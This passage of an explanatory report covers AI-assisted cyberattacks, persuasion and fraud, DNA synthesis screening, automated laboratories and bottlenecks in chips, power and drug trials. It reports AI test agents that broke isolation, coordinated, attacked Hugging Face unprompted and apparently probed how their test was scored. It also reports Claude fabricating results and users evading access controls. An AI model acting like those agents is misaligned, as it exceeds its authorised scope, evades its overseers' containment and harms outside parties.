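| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A mistake in the set-up also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with strong protection throughout. It also reports almost no progress at avoiding detection, with Astra scoring 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

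Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks without human help. He points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

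### What has happened outside tests

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese government sponsored the group. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Some of Claude's reported results were made up, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers still had to check them. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to verify its account.

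In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists similar incidents at other organisations.

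The Hugging Face attack was an accident, but its size makes it relevant to misuse. A lone attacker who controls a capable model can run hundreds of copies of it and have them share what they learn. The attack apparently did not require OpenAI's best model, since OpenAI says that Astra, which it had not yet released, played no part.

By autumn 2026 many more attackers were using AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (ITPro, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Late that month an attack led the Department for Work and Pensions to take online services down for several days. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though the investigation was unfinished (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). The department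 continued to pay pensions and benefits and said it had no evidence that personal details had been stolen (The Korea Times, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026).

The NCSC found that the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, AI seems to have given hackers labour more than knowledge, whereas the fear about biological weapons is that it will supply knowledge. Extra labour can still be dangerous, because a shortage of skilled labour used to limit how many targets a group could attack.

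Persuasion and fraud need even less equipment, and AI is already very good at both. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is worrying because fraudsters also have to persuade strangers to part with money. However, people in experiments have agreed to have the conversation, while a fraudster has to get the victim's attention first. An earlier AISI study in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, but that total does not show how much of it involved AI. The best-known case is the engineering firm Arup,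 which lost about $25 million that year after an employee joined a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues.

### What past attacks have cost

The most expensive cyberattack on record is probably NotPetya, malicious software that Russia's military released against Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion, according to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its entire computer network. It could restore a vital set of records only because a power cut had disconnected one computer in Ghana before the software reached it.

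Attacks on health services have cost less than NotPetya, but they have affected patients directly. The table compares NotPetya with two of these attacks and with a recent attack on a manufacturer. The costs are estimates and do not all include the same kinds of loss.

| Attack | Estimated cost | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, worldwide, 2017 | $10 billion | Ports, factories and offices stopped work |
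| WannaCry, English health service, 2017 | £92 million | About 19,000 cancelled appointments |
| Change Healthcare, United States, 2024 | $3.1 billion to its owner | Delayed prescriptions and payments to hospitals |
| Jaguar Land Rover, Britain, 2025 | £1.9 billion | About five weeks of lost car production |

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, have also led to patients' deaths. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compared patients at American hospitals during these attacks with patients at other times. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people insured by Medicare, the programme for older Americans, from 2016 to 2021. The true total must be higher, since their data left out younger patients, but still far below the death toll of a serious epidemic.

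NotPetya cost about $10 billion, or 1% of the $1 trillion used as one threshold for a major disease outbreak in the survey of Active Site forecasters. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London described a hypothetical attack on the world's payment systems that would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, well above that threshold. No real cyberattack has cost close to that much.

Past losses do not set an upper limit either, because NotPetya's makers were aiming at Ukraine and most criminals want victims who can still pay. AI could also increase total losses by making large attacks more common, even if no single attack was worse than NotPetya. Ten attacks of that size in a year would cost $100 billion, or more if the victims had to compete for the same repair staff.

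### From intrusion to lasting damage

A hacker can do physical damage without explosives. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers changed the temperatures of supermarket refrigerators in France, with around 700 victims. Three weeks later a similar attack hit shops in at least eight other European countries. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that attackers set some freezers to 50°C and that one Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat. Nobody knows who was responsible, and investigators have not reported that the attackers used AI.

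The attacks ruined food, but the reports do not describe permanent damage to the refrigerators. Technicians worked through the night to disconnect the equipment. The damage depended on which equipment a shop had. In Ireland, the problem affected one model at 13 SuperValu stores, according to Outlook India's *From France To Sweden*.

Destroying industrial machinery is harder for an intruder than changing a temperature setting. Two plants may use the same pump for different purposes, so an intruder who can see its controls still has to know what each reading means and what changing a setting would do. Many machines also have mechanical safety devices that no software can switch off.

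Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known cyberattack to cause physical damage. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Ralph Langner, an engineer who analysed the software, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that its makers must have tested it on a working copy of the equipment. If he is right, even this purely digital weapon required physical capacity that few organisations outside governments have.

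AI may supply part of the missing knowledge. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. In April 2026 Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems and failed to complete it, but the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, and a real plant has decades of repairs and local changes that its drawings may not show. The staff at Stepnogorsk had a similar problem when they tried to follow another institute's instructions.

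How long the harm lasts depends largely on how long repairs take. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within hours by sending staff to switch it back on by hand. If the hackers had destroyed large transformers, which manufacturers build to order, some areas might have waited a year or more for replacements.

A shortage of trained people could also delay recovery, even when nothing physical has broken. Suppose 100 hospital groups are attacked at once, each needs 50 specialists for a month, and the country has 1,000 specialists. Only 20 groups can recover at a time, so the last 20 wait four months before their repairs begin. AI could speed up much of this work, but somebody still has to replace faulty equipment and check that scanners and drug pumps are safe to use.

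### Chips and electricity for the attacker

AI-assisted attackers also face a physical constraint, because their models run on chips that need electricity. This constraint hardly matters when they attack a single target. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50. Such a run processes about 73 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

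The need for computing hardware becomes serious when someone attacks many targets at once. Running the same attack on 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million and use 731 billion tokens. To finish in 15.4 hours, the attacker's chips would have to process about 13 million tokens a second. The attacker would have to own, rent or steal a large amount of data-centre equipment. A government could afford this more easily than a small criminal group, though the group could get the same result with less equipment by spreading the attacks over several months.

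Renting also gives the companies that provide AI a chance to notice misuse. Anthropic, for example, closed the accounts of the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. This protection weakens when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone with enough chips can then run it privately. Haigh, citing AISI, says open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and he expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. After that, attackers would need only computing power, which would limit how many attacks they could run at once but do little to protect any particular victim.

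### Why fixes arrive late

AI can help defenders write a fix within hours of finding a flaw, but installing it often takes longer. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited about two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it. According to the UK's National Audit Office, all the health organisations that WannaCry infected were running versions of Windows that they had not updated or that Microsoft no longer fully supported.

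Hospitals have to be careful with software updates because they cannot switch off a ward's equipment whenever one appears, and they need to know that it will not make a device malfunction. The audit office found that some scanners ran old versions of Windows that hospitals could not update themselves, because the suppliers managed the equipment. When a supplier stops providing updates, the hospital has to isolate the machine from the network or buy another one.

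Factories and shops have the same problem. The security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries, many with outdated software. Khaleej Times' *Hackers target supermarket freezers as Europe moves to prevent further attacks* (2026) describes how European retailers hurried to update their equipment or disconnect it from the internet after the November attacks. The French attacks three weeks earlier had already shown the equipment was at risk.

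A delay in installing a fix becomes more dangerous if AI helps attackers exploit the flaw sooner, for example one day after the fix is released instead of 30.

| Time to install the fix | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 60 days | 30 | 59 |
| Never | No end | No end |

In this example, an organisation that never installs fixes is exposed with or without AI, though AI may make an attack on it more likely. The careful organisation is affected most, because installing fixes within a week used to keep it safe and no longer does. For this reason, the NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to take equipment offline if they cannot update or monitor it.

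### Whether AI favours attack or defence

People who expect attackers to gain more point out that an intruder needs to find only one way in, while the defender has to close them all. Attackers can also use a new model immediately, without first testing whether it disrupts a hospital. AI makes it practical to attack small organisations that once didn't justify a skilled hacker's time, and many of these have basic weaknesses. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes, including deceptive messages and misused accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, which summarises the NCSC's annual report.

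One reason AI may favour defenders over attackers is that software companies can search their own code for flaws before they sell it, and AI developers can give defenders their best models first. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. AISI notes that defenders have already reported significant progress in using AI to find flaws.

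Sceptics add that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions about those models, but weaker evidence about later ones, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers need time to adopt new tools. The sharp rise in reported attacks came only in November 2026, and may be partly because victims had become more likely to suspect AI.

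The balance probably differs between organisations. A large technology company that can repair its own software and update every customer's copy overnight may become safer than it was before AI. A hospital or small manufacturer depends on suppliers, has little spare money and cannot easily stop work, so it may become less safe even as the software on sale improves. If defenders get the best models four to six months before criminals have equivalents, the technology company can fix most of the flaws the models find in that time, but a hospital that needs three years to replace its scanners will still be using the old ones when the criminals catch up.

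## Whether control of materials and equipment can hold

Once thousands of people have downloaded a capable open-weight model, no company can take back the knowledge in it. If AI spreads knowledge of biology in this way, governments will depend more on limiting what an attacker can buy. They already protect the public from nuclear weapons largely by guarding fissile material. Biological weapons need no ingredient as rare as plutonium, and most laboratory goods have innocent uses. Synthetic DNA is the best candidate for control, because specialist companies make it to order and see the sequence each customer requests.

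### How synthesis screening works

In synthesis screening, makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check each order and each customer. Gammack describes the process from a screening company's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares the order with sequences of concern, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, its staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

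The customer check is necessary because orders that match a sequence of concern rarely come from attackers. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests also need pieces of dangerous viruses. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, 1,000 of them match, and one of those comes from an attacker. Refusing every match would block 999 legitimate orders to stop that one. Questioning the customers takes time, but it lets most of the research continue.

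Companies started screening though no law required it. The synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 drew attention to the danger, and private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced its own measures in 2009. The US health department issued recommendations in 2010 and extended them in 2023 to makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory (EBRC, *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem*, 2025).

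Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. For this reason many DNA companies want the government to regulate them. Established companies may also benefit from rules that raise their rivals' costs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests, as one of the policy's challenges.

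### Who has to screen

The United States has gone furthest towards making screening compulsory. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that certified suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The benchtop machines they sell must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with a limited exception for offline use.

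A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money, but it relied on suppliers to certify their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST will test them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It encourages their suppliers to screen them anyway, but nothing requires it. A later president could also change the policy without asking Congress. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford told the journal *Science* that he welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out to *Science* that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones.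 The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines but does not require them to.

Two bills in Congress, one in the Senate and one in the House, would go further. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants legislators to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

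The heads of several AI companies support such a law. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the letter's warning that the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors may "meaningfully erode". AI companies have an interest in this remedy, because it puts the cost on another industry. But Amodei also called that month for mandatory outside testing of AI models.

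Screening appears to remain voluntary across the European Union. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would add biosecurity safeguards. According to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, the European Parliament and the Council had not begun formal scrutiny of the main regulation by the middle of 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* reports that the position member states agreed in June was on a companion law covering modified microbes and transplanted organs.

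Britain relies on screening guidance it published in 2024. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering a legal duty to screen, possibly by amending existing laws. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a laboratory, announced by the government in October, that will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats. The laboratory has up to £300 million of public funding and company commitments, but it does not create a duty to screen.

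American rules may still change what companies do elsewhere. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep access to the American market, which could spread the practice faster than a treaty would. That incentive is weak for a supplier with few American customers.

### How much screening could stop

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the non-profit Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which companies might let a dangerous order through.

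Even a system that met these targets would need to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Suppose 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of those catch a dangerous one, so 72% of all companies would stop it. An attacker who picks a company at random has a 28% chance of getting the order filled. If companies only refuse, he can try others, and his chance of success within three attempts is 63%. If the first company to refuse also reports him and the police stop him, his chance stays at 28%. These figures assume that he does not know which companies are careless, which is why Sentinel Bio wants to keep attackers uncertain about that.

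Audits and studies have found that screening misses some orders it should catch, though ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) notes that researchers have since fixed at least one of the gaps. Monrad and colleagues, who have long been among screening's main supporters, accept that advances in AI and biotechnology could make it less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

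Screening also does little to stop people who already have what they need. Bruce Ivins, the apparent sender of the anthrax letters, worked with anthrax in a government laboratory. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

### Why mismatched equipment causes delay

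Export controls are an older way of limiting supplies, and they apply mainly to governments and large organisations. A company must get a licence before it sends certain materials, equipment or technical information abroad, and its government can refuse one if the buyer looks suspicious.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports export controls, although she found that past weapons programmes had more trouble using materials than getting them. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she explains that controls can force a covert programme to collect equipment from several sources instead of ordering everything from one good supplier. The pieces may not work together, or may suit a different purpose. Staff then need more research and experiments to make them fit, which exposes gaps in their knowledge. The programme loses time, and may stop if the staff cannot solve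 the problems.

Her explanation fits what happened at Stepnogorsk, where a well-funded state plant needed three years to adapt a process to its own equipment. It is harder to say how much delay export controls have caused, because secrecy and poor management also held back covert programmes, and her article does not identify a programme that export controls stopped.

If she is right, export controls work partly by increasing the skill a programme needs. AI could therefore weaken them by helping engineers adapt whatever equipment they managed to buy. The controls also offer less protection against a small group that can buy ordinary laboratory goods in its own country.

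She also wants inspections added to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. She thinks the cases of Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo suggest that merely expecting a visit from inspectors or the police can lead a programme to pause, move its equipment or destroy some of its stock. Such interruptions are particularly damaging to work with living material, so an inspection could delay a programme even if the inspectors found nothing.

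### Laboratories that need fewer people

Skill protects the public even when someone has obtained the right materials. Self-driving laboratories could weaken that protection, because machines do the bench work.

In the Shanghai laboratory that Turner describes, AI agents already turn plain-language requests into experiments. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in 2026 that their system, AutoDNA, had run for about 200 hours, as long as a technician works in five 40-hour weeks, while people mainly restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures.

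In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein without living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, the machines tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the ingredients and supervised the equipment.

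The project used one well-understood protein and no living cells, so it avoided the problem of keeping cells healthy. It shows that AI can improve a process through repeated physical trials when machines can measure the result, but it provides much less evidence about work in which an experienced person has to notice that something looks wrong.

Neither project tested whether a novice could do anything dangerous. Still, automation can spread skill in ways that written instructions cannot. A novice who follows another laboratory's instructions has to adapt them to his own equipment, but a customer of a remote laboratory sends the request to a place where the process already works. The customer also doesn't need to know how to maintain the machines, because the laboratory's staff do that.

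An attacker who uses such a laboratory has to tell its owner what he wants done. The owner can check who he is, review the request and record every step, whereas someone working alone at an ordinary bench leaves no such record. But deciding whether a request is dangerous is harder than comparing DNA with a list, because the same techniques can be used for medicine or misuse.

An attacker could keep his work private by owning the machines, but he would have to pay for them and repair them. Olvera's practitioners say that today's automated laboratories also need experts to recalibrate them for each new kind of work. So at present, automation can greatly reduce his need for skill only if he gives up privacy. The danger would grow if manufacturers produced cheap, reliable machines that could do many kinds of work. They have already built a standard device for copying DNA, which once required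 "golden hands".

Governments can set rules for automated laboratories while there are still few of them and they are expensive. The American policy on benchtop synthesisers is a possible model because it builds the check into the machine. A laboratory robot could likewise require authorisation before running certain experiments. As NTI describes it, however, the policy covers DNA, RNA and the machines that make them, and sets no general rules for automated laboratories.

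Few people are working on this. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on automated laboratories and on companies that do experiments for others. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. DNA companies took their first joint steps on screening in 2009, and the United States adopted a policy with verification and penalties 17 years later. Rules for automated laboratories would have to come much faster to be in place before these laboratories become common.

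### Limiting supplies or limiting answers

AI companies already try to withhold dangerous knowledge by restricting what their models will say. This has practical advantages over controlling materials and equipment. Only a few companies make the most capable models, while supply controls depend on many sellers in many countries. Each AI company can change its safeguards for every user within hours, and a refusal can stop a plan before the person has bought anything.

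Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, nevertheless think physical controls may hold up better as AI improves. AI agents that write code can help people remove the safeguards from specialised biological models, but they cannot so easily get past a company that has to make and ship DNA. Righetti and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory screening and oversight of remote laboratories. They also want tighter access to data on dangerous pathogens, which may be the main thing the biological models still lack.

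Physical controls also apply each time someone needs more material. A leaked model can produce any number of answers, but an attacker whose experiment fails may have to place another order, which gives a supplier another chance to notice him. This advantage is slight if he needs only a small amount and succeeds quickly.

Experience with Claude suggests that restrictions on models do little to stop governments. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which its models might have supported work on biological weapons. Anthropic said that users linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evaded its access controls. It could not easily tell whether their research was harmful, and it did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. It concluded that AI companies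 need to verify users through their accounts and institutions, much as DNA companies do.

An August 2026 report from RAND, which ScholarPeer summarises, compares six kinds of attacker, from individuals with few resources to states whose science nearly matches America's. It finds that the attackers easiest to block are often the hardest to deter. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker. A state can usually get both, but it has more to lose from retaliation. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. The report considers only disasters at least about ten times as large as COVID-19, so its priorities may not suit smaller attacks.

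The table applies this reasoning to the two kinds of control. Its entries are judgements, because nobody has measured how many attackers either control has stopped.

| Actor | Restrictions on models | Controls on supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | Strong while the best models are closed, since he depends on their guidance | Strong if all suppliers screen, since he has no institution to vouch for him |
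| Expert with a legitimate laboratory | Weak, since he has much of the knowledge already | Weak, since his orders look normal, though records could help investigators identify him |
| Well-funded group | Moderate at first, then weak once it can run an open-weight model | Moderate, since large or unusual purchases cause delay and may attract attention |
| State | Weak | Weak at preventing a programme, but export controls may delay it |

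Neither restrictions on models nor controls on materials and equipment do much to stop a trained insider, so using both leaves that problem largely unsolved. Against novices, the two together work better than either alone, but not as well as multiplying their separate effects would suggest, because a person resourceful enough to get around a model's restrictions is probably also better than average at obtaining supplies.

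The RAND report proposes nine overlapping defences, including a way to combine warning signs. An AI company may notice strange questions and a DNA supplier may notice a strange order, and each may dismiss what it sees, but the two signals together could justify an investigation. Sharing these signals would expose some innocent researchers to suspicion, so the system would need limits on who can see the data and how long they keep it.

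Several of the nine defences would weaken if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Haigh cites an estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also holds for biology, the knowledge in today's best models will be freely available well before the hardest defence is ready.

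## What limits medicines, protective goods and industrial output now

How long people stay exposed to a new danger depends partly on how fast factories can make medicines, masks and other defences. Factories, power stations and medical trials also determine how soon AI's benefits reach people. Even AI companies can't get all the chips, memory and electricity they want, though they have more money to expand than companies in almost any other industry.

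### The supplies AI itself needs

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, cannot keep up with its orders. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that the company was short of capacity for its most advanced chips and for packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one unit. Nvidia and Apple take most of the available capacity.

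Packaging capacity is nevertheless growing quickly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that TSMC can package just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027, which would more than double its capacity in a year. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips.) Part of the shortage exists because neither TSMC nor its equipment makers had planned for how much new equipment TSMC would need. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much as it had first estimated.

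Memory chip production is harder to expand. Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's working memory (DRAM), is delivering about half of what its customers ask for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. It has already sold about 75% of its 2027 output and will not start moving equipment into its new Hiroshima factory until the second half of 2028. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* reports that SK Hynix, another of the three, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. One of its new plants will cost $13 billion and will not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

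These forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. Micron's figure may also overstate the shortage, because customers who expect to receive half of what they order have a reason to order more than they need. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that some investors were asking whether record spending would end in oversupply. Fear of a glut can prolong a shortage, because a company that expects prices to collapse will hesitate to build a factory that takes years to pay for itself.

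Data centres' demand for memory is already affecting other buyers. According to projections in CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, and manufacturers have good reason to supply them before the makers of phones and home computers. This is a small, early case of what Binder expects to happen with machinery, where investors in robots would outbid other buyers.

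Electricity is scarce for a different mix of reasons. GE Vernova, an American gas turbine manufacturer, had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts (GW) of turbines at the end of June, up from 100 GW three months earlier (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. By the end of September, the total had reached 122 GW (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*). GE Vernova plans to have the capacity to build 30 GW a year by 2030, and even at that rate the September total would take four years to build. It has already collected more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for one site in Ohio, but does not expect to ship much before 2028 and 2029 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*).

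Other kinds of power equipment are easy to buy. GE Vernova's wind orders fell sharply in the same quarter because American demand for onshore turbines was weak. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the world's solar factories to have the capacity to make more than 1,100 GW of panels a year by the end of 2024, over twice what it thought buyers would install. Panels produce much less than their rated power on average, and data centres run all night, so solar power needs storage or another source as well. Still, the spare factory capacity means the world has not reached a physical limit on building power supplies.

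New power stations also have to wait for a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks the American queue, found that the typical project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a connection to operating, compared with less than two years in 2008. Building a solar farm takes a fraction of that time. Much of the rest is spent on studies, permits, disputes over who pays for upgrades, and waiting for earlier applicants.

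| What is needed | How long more of it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for chip packaging | Up to eight months for delivery, compared with three to six before | Tom's Hardware |
| A new memory factory | Several years, and $15–20 billion | CSIS |
| A gas turbine ordered now | Delivery slots on sale for 2030 to 2032 | MarketBeat |
| A connection to the American grid | Nearly five years for projects completed in 2023 | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
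| A new transmission line | Four to eight years in advanced economies | IEA, *Energy and AI* (2025) |

A data centre needs every input in the table, so doubling the supply of packaged chips in a year will not double AI's computing power if there is too little memory or electricity.

### How many robots there are

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in its *Press Releases* (2026). They installed 542,000 in 2024, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), and IFR puts China's share at 54%. The number in use rose by 9% in 2025 to five million.

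At 9% growth a year, the number of robots doubles in eight years. Davidson and Hadshar think fully automatic factories could double it in about a year. To double today's total in a year, manufacturers would have to build five million robots, eight times as many as factories installed in 2025, plus replacements for those that wore out.

Many factories could use more robots without waiting for better ones. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, about seven times the world average of 152. Part of the difference is due to what countries make, since robots suit car and electronics factories better than clothing workshops. Low wages explain some of the rest, because a robot saves little money where labour is cheap. AI that made robots easier to program could help smaller companies that cannot afford specialists, but it would not change the wages they weigh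 against the cost of a robot.

Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place that repeat a set task, but an industrial explosion would need machines that can do many jobs. Shipments of professional service robots, which work mainly outside the production line, are growing faster. Companies shipped almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%, and 117,000 of them move goods.

Few humanoid robots are being made, despite the publicity. The research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, or one for every 46 industrial robots. Elon Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that the company aimed to build about 5,000 of its Optimus robots that year, but press reports in the summer put the number built so far in the hundreds. Shipments are also a poor measure of useful work, because laboratories, universities and exhibitions buy many of these machines. Shipments are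 growing fast from a tiny base, so the 2025 total can't tell us much about 2030.

Robots will compete with data centres for some of the same parts. Micron estimates that a humanoid robot could need 200 gigabytes of memory or more. A hundred million robots would need as much memory as 1.25 billion laptops with 16 gigabytes each, or nearly five years of worldwide PC sales. Manufacturers would have to build the memory factories several years before the robots.

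### From an idea to a patient

AI can help much more with some stages of developing a new medicine than with others. The table combines two older industry estimates. The times before human trials come from Paul and colleagues' 2010 analysis of drug companies' productivity. The rest comes from an analysis of trials between 2011 and 2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and its partners.

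| Stage | Average time | Share that goes on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | – |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | – |
| Phase 1 trial: is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 trial: does it seem to work in patients? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 trial: does it work in a large group? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% |

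The times add up to 16 years. If AI reduced the search for a molecule from 4.5 years to six months, the whole process would still take 12 years. Multiplying the percentages shows that about 8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach patients.

AI could therefore do more good by choosing better drugs than by finding them faster. If it halved the failures in phase 2, the pass rate would rise from 29% to about 64%, and the chance that a drug entering trials reaches patients would rise to nearly 18%. Trials using the same number of hospitals and volunteers would then yield more than twice as many medicines. Choosing better drugs is harder than designing a molecule. Many drugs fail in phase 2 because scientists have misunderstood the disease, and the data that would correct them often have to come from patients.

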